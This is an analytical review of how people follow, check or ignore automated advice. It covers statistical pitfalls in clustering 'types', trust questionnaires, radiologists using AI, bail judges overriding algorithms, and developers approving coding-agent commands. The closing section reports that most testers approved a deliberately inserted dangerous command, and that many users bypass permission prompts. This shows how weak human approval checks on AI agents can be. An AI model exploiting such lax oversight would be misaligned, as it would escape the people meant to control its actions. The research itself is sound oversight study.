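Growth mixture models extend the method to change over time by giving each class its own average curve. Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran reported a serious problem with these models in 2003. *Mixture class recovery* summarises their finding that several classes could look optimal even when the population was a single group, if the data were not normally distributed. The extra classes only helped the model fit a lopsided distribution.

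*Extracting Spurious Latent Classes in Growth Mixture Modeling With Nonnormal Errors* traces the confusion to two legitimate uses of growth mixture modeling, finding subgroups and approximating an oddly shaped distribution with a few simple curves. Both uses rely on the same fit statistics, so researchers can end up labeling the curves in a good approximation as subgroups. Compliance rates that pile up at 0 and 1 are far from normal, so a growth mixture model that assumes normality could easily find too many types of operator.

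### Fitting a model of learning to each person

Cognitive models start from explicit rules for how people think. The researcher writes down several candidate rules, fits each one to a person's sequence of responses, and compares the rules using a criterion such as BIC. The result for each person is the rule that scores best, along with its fitted parameters.

The most relevant application is a 2024 study of how people learn how reliable an aid is. In three experiments with eight conditions, 240 students classified ships with automated advice. After each of 120 to 160 decisions, they saw whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. In most conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning during the task.

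One candidate was the delta rule, in which each outcome moves the estimate by a fixed fraction of the surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. With an estimate of 0.70 and a learning rate α of 0.2, a single error by the aid lowers the estimate to 0.56. After the same error, a Bayesian learner who assumes constant reliability and has seen the aid succeed 35 times out of 50 would lower the estimate only from 0.70 to 0.69. In a "two-kernel" version of the delta rule, a person tracks a slow and a fast estimate and switches to the fast one when the two diverge.

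BIC summed over everyone in a condition favoured the two-kernel rule in seven of the eight conditions, but individuals varied much more. For 83% of the students, one model was clearly best. The table shows how those students divided among the models, with ranges across the eight conditions.

| Best-fitting account | Share of clear cases |
|---|---|
| Delta rule, with one or two learning rates | 26–61% |
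| Recalling past outcomes, with extra weight on recent ones | 0–43% |
| Keeping an estimate until it seems wrong, then jumping | 9–37% |
| No learning | 7–47% |
| Bayesian learning with constant reliability | 0–9% |

The winner for the group was therefore a minority choice in at least one condition. In the one exception among the eight conditions, a single unusual student had changed the winner by shifting the total, so summing the fits has the same weakness as averaging the rates.

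The low share for Bayesian learning is also relevant to the trust clusters, because the model behind the "Bayesian decision makers" gives old and new experience equal weight too. Chung and Yang did not test that model against models that give recent outcomes more weight. But their aid's reliability was constant, so people had less reason to favour recent experience, and the model may well have fit their participants better than it fit the students.

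Individual fits also have limits. They can only show which of the tested rules fits a student best, and even that rule may fit badly, as the recall model did for some of the students it fit best. The threshold for a clear case was a Bayes factor of 3.2, equivalent to a BIC difference of only 2.3. The label also depends on the situation. "No learning" was most common in a condition where reliability dropped only a little and then recovered, so there was less to learn. The models also describe what students believed about the aid, and those beliefs don't necessarily determine how often students followed it.

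### Inferring reliance without a first answer

Other cognitive models deal with an older problem. If people see the advice together with the case, nobody knows what they would have answered alone. A model published in 2022 estimates this from blocks of trials without AI, using each person's ability and each item's difficulty. Let θ be the chance that the person would have been right alone, and α the chance of switching to the AI after an initial disagreement. When the AI is right,

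agreement = θ + (1 − θ) × α

Someone who agrees with 88% of the AI's right answers has an α of 0.70 if they would get 60% right alone, but only 0.20 if they would get 85% right alone.

In the experiment, 60 people classified noisy photographs, alternating between blocks with and without AI advice. The model estimated a separate α for each person at every combination of their own confidence and the AI's. The inferred patterns resembled those of 75 other people who had answered before seeing the advice. Because the comparison was between different people, it supports the model's estimates for the group more than its estimates for any individual.

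Later work also considers emotion and cognitive style. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* argues that emotions such as trust can drive reliance, as well as a weighing of costs and benefits. Li and Lu (2024), in *Decoding AI’s Nudge*, model how different forms of AI assistance change the weight people give to different information and find that the effect varies with cognitive style.

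The successor closest to the question of types is Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues (2024), in *Mix and Match*. They criticise earlier models, including the one from 2022, for describing an average decision-maker. That is a little unfair to a model that estimated a separate policy for each person, but it did not look for types. Lu and colleagues assume *K* types, each of which forms its own judgment, weighs the expected utility of accepting and rejecting the advice, and accepts with probability

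1 / (1 + exp[−δ × (utility of accepting − utility of rejecting)])

The parameter δ is the type's sensitivity to the difference in utility. In tests on behavioural data, Lu and colleagues' method predicted people's decisions better than the baseline methods.

The formula also shows how continuous variation in δ across a population can look like a set of distinct strategies. If accepting is better by 0.4 units, a person with a δ of 1 accepts 60% of the time and a person with a δ of 10 accepts 98% of the time. The first resembles a matcher and the second resembles an all-or-none follower, although both use the same rule.

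### Testing whether the groups are types

Simulation is the most direct test. The researcher fits a single smooth distribution to the real data, uses it to generate perhaps a thousand artificial datasets with the same numbers of people and trials, and runs the same clustering on each. If 300 of them yield groups as distinct as those in the real data, the original groups are weak evidence of types. The artificial data must reproduce features of the real data such as skew and the limits at 0 and 1. Otherwise the researcher will mistake those features for groups, as happened with the growth mixture models.

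A researcher can also fit a continuous model and see whether it does as well as one with separate groups. The single beta distribution fitted to the last quarter of Schuler and Yang's alarm experiment has no groups, just a curve that is high at both ends, yet it came close to the actual numbers of high and low compliers. Most of those students responded in an extreme way, but their compliance counts don't show that they belonged to separate types.

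Predicting new data is a harder test, provided the data are new. Chung and Yang built a decision tree that predicts a person's trust type from a questionnaire. They set aside a fifth of the sample for testing and report an accuracy of 70.0%. Calling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would also be right for 91 of the 130 people, or 70%. The test set may not have been separate, either. A fifth of 130 is 26 people, and no number of correct answers out of 26 gives 70.0%. The reported figures, including success rates of 88% for disbelievers and 100% for oscillators, exactly fit a test on all 130 people, which would include those used to build the tree.

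For strategies, a useful version of this test assigns each operator to a type using half of their decisions, then uses the type to predict the other half. This prediction should be compared with one based on the operator's own compliance rate. If the types are real and complete, knowing an operator's exact rate should not improve the prediction once their type is known.

Replication is limited evidence that the three trust groups are real. The groups first appeared in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), then in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) and again in Chung and Yang's study. But the 2020 paper and Chung and Yang's study clustered people on the same two features, average trust and model error. Dividing a continuum along those features would also tend to separate people with low trust, people whom the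 model fit poorly and everyone else. Two other teams, whose work Chung and Yang review, used different features and each found two groups.

Replication is stronger when the groups also differ on measures that were not used in the clustering. In both the 2022 and the 2024 study, disbelievers had expected less of automation than the other groups, so their low trust ratings are unlikely to be just noise. But the same difference would appear if expectations and trust rose together along a continuum, so the label should also have to predict something that average trust alone does not.

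In *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, a response to Bauer and Curran, Muthén defends the search for classes if researchers combine new statistical tests with checks of this kind. His example is whether poor development in mathematics between grades 7 and 10 predicts dropping out of high school. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012), in *Factors Affecting the Adequacy and Preferability of Semiparametric Groups-Based Approximations*, instead study groups as approximations to continuous differences. On that view, a manager could reasonably divide operators into three training groups without believing that three types exist. But two operators on either side of a boundary may be almost identical, so the manager should not treat them very differently because of their labels.

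### Operators who change strategy

All of these methods can go wrong if people change strategy during the measurement period. Suppose every operator starts by checking each alarm, then switches permanently to following without checking. If the switches are spread evenly from the first alarm to the last, blind compliance over the session will range evenly from 0 to 100%. K-means with three clusters would then find "types" centred at 17%, 50% and 83%, but these would only be people who switched late, midway and early in the same pattern of behaviour.

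The average is also misleading, because mean blind compliance in this group is 50% even though hardly anyone mixed the two responses throughout the session. Compliance among Schuler and Yang's students changed enough from one quarter of the session to the next that a single label would have misdescribed many of them.

The order of decisions can distinguish strategies that produce the same rate. An operator who checks the first ten of 20 alarms and follows the next ten blindly has the same rate as one who mixes ten of each at random. But if the ten checks fell at random among the 20 alarms, the chance of only one switch between checking and following blindly would be about 1 in 92,000.

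Lu and colleagues estimate a separate mix of types for each decision, so the same person can behave like different types on different tasks. A hidden Markov model also takes into account the order of the decisions. It assumes that each person is in one of several unobserved states and may move to another after each trial. If the chance of leaving the checking state is 2% per trial, checking lasts 50 trials on average. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) describes such a model with two strategies, including an "engaged" state in which people's choices depend on what they have learned from rewards. The probability of switching can depend on a person's characteristics. A researcher could use this kind of model to report how long operators tend to check before they stop, which a single label per person cannot show. Fitting the model requires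 every operator's decisions in sequence, which can't be recovered from published following rates.

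## What predicts whether a person follows, checks or ignores an aid

Researchers have tried to predict how people will use an aid from stable traits, expertise, and states that change during the task, such as confidence in one's own answer. Several of these predict how much people say they trust an aid, but they are much worse at predicting what people do with it. A questionnaire that could predict behavior would let managers identify the operators who will comply with every alarm and those who will ignore them all, and train each group before it started work.

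### Stated trust and actual behaviour

In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and their dependence on automation, meaning how often they used it or agreed with it. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence. If both measures followed bell curves, a person with above-average trust would have a 55% chance of above-average dependence. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the lowest came from 18 people and the highest from six. Patton describes the average as weighted, but 0.15 is the unweighted mean of the listed values, and weighting them by sample size gives 0.16.

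Trust and behaviour also respond differently to the aid's reliability. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a later version of the review, reports that higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased dependence.

There is less evidence on checking, and it is contradictory. In the eye-movement studies that Patton reviewed, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31, but these studies had only 41 participants in total. In another experiment, 45 people could ask for more information before accepting or rejecting a suggestion, and those with more trust checked more, with a correlation of +0.35.

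Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found stronger links between trust and compliance. Students steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions while an aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. Compliance meant following any of these recommendations. It correlated with trust at 0.45 in Experiment 1, which had 72 students. In Experiment 2, which had 56, the correlation was 0.59 for students who saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation and 0.67 for those who did not. Showing the aid's confidence made no significant difference to compliance or trust.

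Patton's review already includes the figure of 0.45, from a 2021 conference paper on the same experiment, so the figure does not independently confirm the review. It may also come from far fewer than 72 people. Pharmer and colleagues report another correlation from the same questionnaire, 0.36, as not significant, which is possible only with about 30 people or fewer. The direction of influence is also uncertain, because students rated their trust once, after all 40 trials, and the next question asked whether they had followed the advice. Those who had followed it often may have reported more trust to be consistent.

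### Traits

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) compared stated trust with behaviour in 17 US Army aviators. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators handled four simulated flight tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. Before the trials, they completed a six-item questionnaire on their general propensity to trust automation. After each trial, they rated their trust in the automation they had just used.

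Each extra point on the trait questionnaire predicted 1.38 more points of stated trust (p = 0.047), equivalent to a correlation of about 0.49. But neither score predicted whether the aviators turned the automation on unprompted, whether they turned it on when a message suggested it, or how long they left it running. How often they turned it on unprompted varied widely by task, from 87% of trials for managing resources and 75% for tracking a target to 37% for communications and 35% for monitoring systems. They accepted more prompts when they felt their workload was higher.

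Some traits predict trust and behaviour in opposite directions. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversational AI, more agreeable people reported more trust in the assistant but relied on it less. People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI relied on it more but trusted its competence less.

The broadest search for predictive traits was an exploratory University of Michigan study, *Individual Characteristics and Operator Dependence Behaviors in Human-Automation Interaction* (Hidalgo, Schuler and Yang, 2024). It measured 12 characteristics of 52 students, including personality, risk-taking and decision-making style, which gave 28 scores per student. The students then did the tracking and threat-detection tasks. None of the scores correlated with compliance, but four correlated with blind reliance, which means trusting the aid's silence without checking. Students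 who took more risks, put off decisions or depended on other people's guidance relied blindly less often.

The fourth correlation, with rational decision-making, is hard to interpret because Hidalgo and colleagues describe it as positive but report a coefficient of −2.351, which is also implausibly large for a rate between 0 and 1. The other three correlations could easily be chance findings. They define five behaviours, and testing each against 28 scores makes 140 tests, about seven of which would be significant at the 0.05 level by chance alone. Hidalgo and colleagues mention no correction for multiple testing, though they advise caution because the sample is small.

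Complacency potential is a person's tendency to monitor automation too little. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, developed a questionnaire for it and tested it on 475 people online. Those who agreed with statements such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time" expected to monitor less in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car (r = −0.38). Propensity to trust machines was a weaker predictor (r = −0.15). No one in the study monitored a real system, so these correlations show only that answers to one questionnaire predict answers to another.

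Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, has a better record as a predictor. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites several studies in which people with a higher need for cognition accepted fewer wrong AI recommendations. The paper also cites evidence that more trusting students follow AI advice more. But in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), need for cognition did not predict how often people chose to use AI for a task (p = 0.50), whereas a favourable attitude to AI did.

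These findings are compatible because consulting an AI and accepting its answer are separate decisions. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured both in 184 people. Those who thought more highly of AI's capabilities asked for advice more often, but did not follow it significantly more. Age, gender and education did not predict following advice either. Frequent users of generative AI did follow its advice more, but the correlation was only 0.16.

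### Tutors and crowdworkers

One might expect expertise to matter more than personality, since experts have better evidence of their own. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowdworkers to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Participants judged 20 examples in each condition, and the AI was right on 16 of them. The table shows the results when the AI gave only its verdict, with standard deviations in brackets. The rates that follow are calculated from its first two rows.

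| | Tutors | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 66% (21) | 76% (22) |
| Right advice rejected | 21% (17) | 13% (14) |
| Following rate | 77% | 84% |
| Accuracy with AI | 70% | 74% |
| Accuracy without AI | 70% | 71% |

The tutors under-relied significantly more than the crowdworkers and over-relied significantly less, mostly because they were less willing to follow the AI in general. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong advice was 13 points, compared with 11 for the crowdworkers. Both groups followed the AI at rates within five points of its accuracy, yet both would have done better by always following it.

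Expertise is a doubtful explanation for this effect, because without AI the tutors were no more accurate than the crowdworkers. They were also much younger, with a mean age of 22 versus 39. Their training may have made them more confident without making them better at this task, but age or how each group was recruited could also explain the difference.

The tutors' average also hides variation. Each tutor received 16 correct recommendations, so chance alone would give their rejection rates a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The observed standard deviation of 17 points implies that their true rates had a standard deviation of about 14 points, twice the difference between the two groups' averages. The tutors' rates could vary smoothly, or 85% of tutors could reject about 15% of correct recommendations while the rest reject about 53%, which would produce the same mean and spread.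 In the second case, training all tutors to trust the AI more would mostly reach people who already accept most of its correct recommendations.

### Confidence and trust during the task

States that change from case to case, such as confidence, predict behaviour better. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 master's students solve visual puzzles and rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing an AI's answer. In the 206 cases where the AI disagreed with them, students adopted its answer 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% of the time when it was highest. The odds of switching fell by 42% with each extra point of confidence, after allowing for whether the student and the AI were right.

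Confidence also helps explain why trust alone predicts so little. Someone who trusts an aid but trusts their own judgment more has little reason to use it. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether trust at a given moment predicts the next decision. Two groups of 30 laypeople answered science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. In each of 30 cases, participants answered, saw an AI's advice, answered again, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. People with higher trust were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they next disagreed with it. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses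 when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason pooled everyone's decisions, grouped them by trust rating and correlated the groups' averages. They report correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching, which aren't directly comparable with Patton's average of 0.15 because averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. If the chance of switching rose steadily from 30% at a trust rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10, with equal numbers of decisions at each rating, trust would have a correlation of 1.0 with the group averages but only about 0.25 with individual decisions.

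Pooling also mixes differences between people with changes within each person. The same pattern could appear if people who always had high trust switched more often than people who always had low trust. The confidence result has the same ambiguity, since some students may have been more confident throughout. Researchers could separate the two by comparing each rating with that person's average.

Momentary trust still seems useful in practice. When Srinivasan and Thomason showed explanations supporting the AI's answer only at moments of low trust, under-reliance at those moments fell by 13–31%. However, they had to ask people after every case how much they trusted the AI, because they could not infer it accurately enough from behaviour.

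### Why traits predict so little

One explanation is that strategies depend mostly on the situation. The same aviators delegated some tasks more than twice as often as others, which supports this. So does the ship experiment, where students had learned a rule that favoured right turns. In Experiment 1, they followed correct advice to turn right 82% of the time, but correct advice to turn left only 61%.

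The situation doesn't fully explain how people respond to an aid, though. Schuler and Yang's 41 students all had the same task and the same alarm, yet by the end some complied blindly with nearly every alarm and others with almost none. The difference must have come from the students or their experience during the session, even if researchers have not yet identified the cause with a questionnaire.

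The other explanation is that the measures are too noisy and the samples too small. Small samples are certainly a problem. The table uses the standard approximation to show the chance that a study of a given size would find a correlation significant at the 0.05 level.

| Number of people | True correlation of 0.15 | True correlation of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (the aviators) | 9% | 21% |
| 52 (the Michigan students) | 18% | 58% |
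| 184 (the generative AI study) | 53% | 99% |
| 350 | 80% | Over 99% |

The aviator study therefore provides little evidence about whether trait trust affects behaviour. Even with an estimate of exactly zero, the true correlation could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.48 to 0.48. The Michigan study could easily have missed a modest effect too.

Noisy measures are a weaker explanation, at least for propensity to trust. The questionnaire for this trait had a reliability of 0.89 in Merritt and colleagues' sample, and blind compliance in the last quarter of Schuler and Yang's experiment had a reliability of 0.97. With measures this reliable, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.28. Noise matters more for the older complacency questionnaire. Three of its four subscales had reliabilities of only 0.34 to 0.39, which would reduce a true correlation of 0.30 to less than 0.20.

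Small samples can explain why individual studies find no effect, but larger samples have not revealed strong effects either. The largest study in Patton's review had 360 participants and found correlations between trust and compliance of 0.30 for one kind of automation and 0.09 for another. Traits and general trust probably have some influence, but too little to predict which strategy an operator will use.

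Most of these studies also correlate traits with a following rate, so they could miss even a trait that completely determines strategy. Suppose careful operators check every alarm, like population C earlier, and careless ones either always or never comply, like population B. Both groups follow 70% of alarms on average, so the correlation between carefulness and following is zero. Hidalgo and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring checking separately, but they studied only 52 students. A better test would record whether each operator checks, follows blindly or ignores the aid, and would observe several hundred people on more than one task. If people kept the same strategy across tasks, that would point to a lasting trait, even if existing questionnaires could not detect it.

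## Radiologists, judges and other professionals whose average misleads

Most of the evidence so far comes from students and paid volunteers, who lose little by following bad advice. The decisions of radiologists, judges and software developers affect other people, and recent studies have recorded enough of these decisions to examine the strategies behind average compliance.

### Radiologists reading X-rays with AI

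In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each possible abnormality, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. They saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's predicted probabilities, or with both. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that uses only the X-ray. Many chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

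The experiment had three designs. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' cases once, 15 under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without AI and then again with it.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' own probabilities 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. Clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

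Radiologists' average accuracy stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. The AI's predictions also helped when radiologists would have been uncertain without them, and did harm when radiologists would have been confident that nothing was wrong.

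The second pattern may be partly an artefact. A radiologist who once gave a healthy patient a 2% chance of disease will probably give a slightly higher figure on a second reading, with or without AI. Grouping readings by the first answer would therefore make confident radiologists seem to get worse. Grouping them by the AI's prediction avoids this problem and still shows harm.

### How extra information made radiologists worse

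Someone who combines evidence correctly should not become less accurate, on average, after learning more. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their beliefs:

log-odds with AI = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log-odds without AI)

An ideal reasoner would have *b* and *d* equal to 1 and would count only the evidence that the AI adds to their own. The radiologists had a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI provides new evidence that should multiply the odds by four. The correct answer is 50%, but the model predicts the radiologist will say about 30%.

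Underweighting alone would only make the AI less helpful. The harm came from a second mistake, because radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of patients have an abnormality, and that a radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 50% chance. The AI estimates 30%. On its own, that is evidence of an abnormality because it is well above 10%, and the model predicts that the radiologist will raise their estimate to 59%. But the AI's lower estimate is probably based on the same shadow, which is a reason for the radiologist to lower theirs.

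The radiologists' actual reports fit this account. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher probabilities with AI than without it, although correct updating would have lowered them. The table groups their assessments by the response the model predicts. Error is the distance between the reported probability and the specialists' answer, which is coded as 0 or 1. It averaged 0.22 overall.

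| Expected response to the AI | Share of assessments | Observed change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, but not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

These changes, weighted by each group's share, add up to +0.002, which is almost zero. The groups depend partly on the radiologists' answers without AI, which may somewhat distort the sizes of the changes.

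A hospital that tracked only how far its radiologists moved towards the AI and their average accuracy would have concluded that they were using the AI and that it did no harm. It would have missed that patients with uncertain AI predictions were getting worse diagnoses. The AI tended to raise radiologists' estimates for these patients, so many of the extra errors probably meant unnecessary follow-up for people without the abnormality.

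Training all radiologists to follow the AI more would address the underweighting but could make the double counting worse. Agarwal and colleagues instead calculate which cases should go to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Under their policy for cloudy areas in the lungs, radiologists would take part in about 51% of cases if missing a diagnosis is very harmful, and in most of those they would not see the AI's prediction. The policy does not account for differences between radiologists, so even those who used the AI well would lose access to it in most cases.

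### Which radiologists benefit

In the experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better with AI. About half would appear to improve even if AI affected nobody, so this figure alone is not evidence that AI helps some radiologists and harms others. In the largest design, each radiologist made 60 assessments with AI and 60 without, so the measured change in one person's error would have a standard error of about 0.05, nearly a quarter of the average error.

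In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper, Yu and colleagues reanalysed data from 140 of the radiologists, covering 15 diagnostic tasks, and found that the effect of AI differed substantially between individuals. A co-senior author said in Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* that "some are helped while others are hurt by it".

Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists benefited from AI, just as training was a poor guide to which tutors would use it well. Less accurate radiologists did not consistently gain more either. A hospital therefore can't assume that junior or weaker staff are the ones who need AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a more promising predictor from a 2026 study by Daniel Martin, in which radiologists with a better sense of their own accuracy gained more from AI.

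Without a reliable predictor, a hospital would have to test each radiologist with and without the AI. If the two tests used different cases, it would need about 400 assessments in each to reduce the standard error to 0.02.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, but judges could overrule it for any reason. They followed 82% of its recommendations overall, with 88% followed when it recommended release and 46% when it recommended detention.

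Angelova and colleagues evaluated the overrides by whether released defendants missed a court date or were arrested again before their case ended, the only risks these judges could legally consider. A judge who releases more people will usually release riskier ones, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the results with those of releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

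Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody could observe whether they would have missed court or committed new offences if released. But the court assigned cases almost at random among judges who worked at similar times, so different judges saw similar defendants. For each risk-score cutoff, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against the share that judge released. They then extended the fitted line to the point where a judge would release everyone. For the whole population, this gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%.

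By this method, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, but that figure is much less certain, with a 95% interval from roughly 41% to 97%.

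The judges who beat the algorithm need not be a separate type. If judges' differences from the algorithm followed a single bell curve with a mean of 2.4 points and a standard deviation of 1.9, about 10% would beat it. But the differences do persist. Judges' performance in the earlier half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance in the later half, after the researchers allowed for noise.

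The judges may have been pursuing other goals, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis for different kinds of misconduct and then weighted each kind by its cost to society. With that weighting, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### What the judges' following rate would have told the court

How often judges overrode the algorithm had no significant relationship with how well they did, so a court manager could not have found the better judges by looking at who followed it. Better and worse judges also overrode it at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

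Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict performance either. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but because the study tested eight characteristics, there was about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one such link by luck. The "better" group was also broad, since it included every judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm. A continuous measure of performance showed the same pattern.

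The judges differed more in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. Worse judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for serious violence. In a survey, the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

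The people judges detained seem to have been no more dangerous than those they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released went on to commit misconduct. If the rate would have been 14.7% had every defendant been released, then only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. This calculation magnifies any error in the 14.7%. The 9% has a standard error of about six points, so the two groups could have been equally risky.

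Angelova and colleagues note that releasing everyone would therefore lower the misconduct rate, but the number of people committing misconduct would rise from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants because more people would be free. They also estimate that automating decisions at the existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year.

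*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) shows why a manager who saw only the 82% and tried to raise it might achieve little. Judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Compliance rose and more defendants went to jail, but misconduct hardly changed.

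### When case assignment looks like strategy

Judges who behave identically can still follow the algorithm at different overall rates if their cases differ. A judge who followed each type of recommendation at these judges' average rate would follow 86% of all recommendations if the algorithm recommended detention in 5% of cases, but only 71% if it did so in 40%.

This was a risk in the bail study because a core group of judges worked the day shifts while other judges covered nights, weekends and holidays. Angelova and colleagues therefore adjusted for the shift and time of each case, and checked that judges received defendants with similar recorded characteristics within these periods. The adjustment assumes that a shift affects every judge in the same way, which would be wrong if one judge was more lenient by day and another was more lenient at night. Their results were similar without the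 adjustment.

The radiology experiment had less need for such corrections because the researchers chose which radiologist read which scans. In ordinary hospital work, difficult scans may go to senior staff. A senior radiologist could override the AI more often simply because the AI makes more mistakes on those scans.

When defendants are assigned unevenly across judges, differences between judges can also become differences between groups of defendants. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that judges varied in how closely they followed algorithmic recommendations. Recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

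This can happen even if no judge treats the two groups differently. Suppose two judges each receive 100 recommendations for leniency.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Follows recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 20 | 80 | 90% |
| Judge Y | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Share who receive leniency | 60% | 77% | 70% overall |

The overall rate of 70% shows neither the difference between the judges nor the 17-point racial gap between defendants. Comparing only defendants who appeared before the same judge would make the gap disappear, but Black defendants would still receive leniency less often overall.

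### Approving the actions of AI agents

Software developers now face a similar task many times a day. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but only 61% of the plans Claude Code proposes. The same people can therefore look compliant or demanding, depending on which decision a manager counts.

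An approval rate of 97% would be well calibrated if 97% of the commands were safe. Most of them probably are. To test whether people reject unsafe commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each person's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. If one real request in 100 were dangerous and users caught them at the same rate, only about one rejection in 22 would stop a dangerous command. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also used the results to argue for replacing manual approval with an automated check.

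Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results are consistent with both a mixture of careful and careless people and a group who all check occasionally. As with populations A and B, the two groups would differ over repeated decisions. The chance that a developer approves ten dangerous commands in a row is about 23% if everyone checks occasionally, but 86% if a few catch everything and the rest catch nothing.

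Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more requests. The early and late results come from different people, so fatigue may not explain the drop. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50.

Interviews provide direct evidence that developers use different strategies. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), some software practitioners paid attention to what the agent was asking for before deciding whether to approve it. One clicked through repeated requests without looking closely, and another sometimes went straight to a mode that bypasses the requests.

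The 97% doesn't cover work done in that mode, because people using it have no requests to approve. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in it, and that nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking. Such rules can make a developer look more cautious when they are checking less. Suppose a developer receives 90 routine requests and ten unusual ones, and approves all the routine ones and seven of the others. Their approval rate is 97%. If they then let all routine commands run automatically, they will see only the ten unusual requests, and their rate will fall to 70%.

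The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them may have stopped approving each step and started watching for problems, which the approval rate does not measure.

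These figures don't show that individual users changed, because people who were comfortable with automatic approval from the start may have been more likely to stay for 750 sessions. The averages also don't show whether some experienced users always approve automatically or most do so some of the time.

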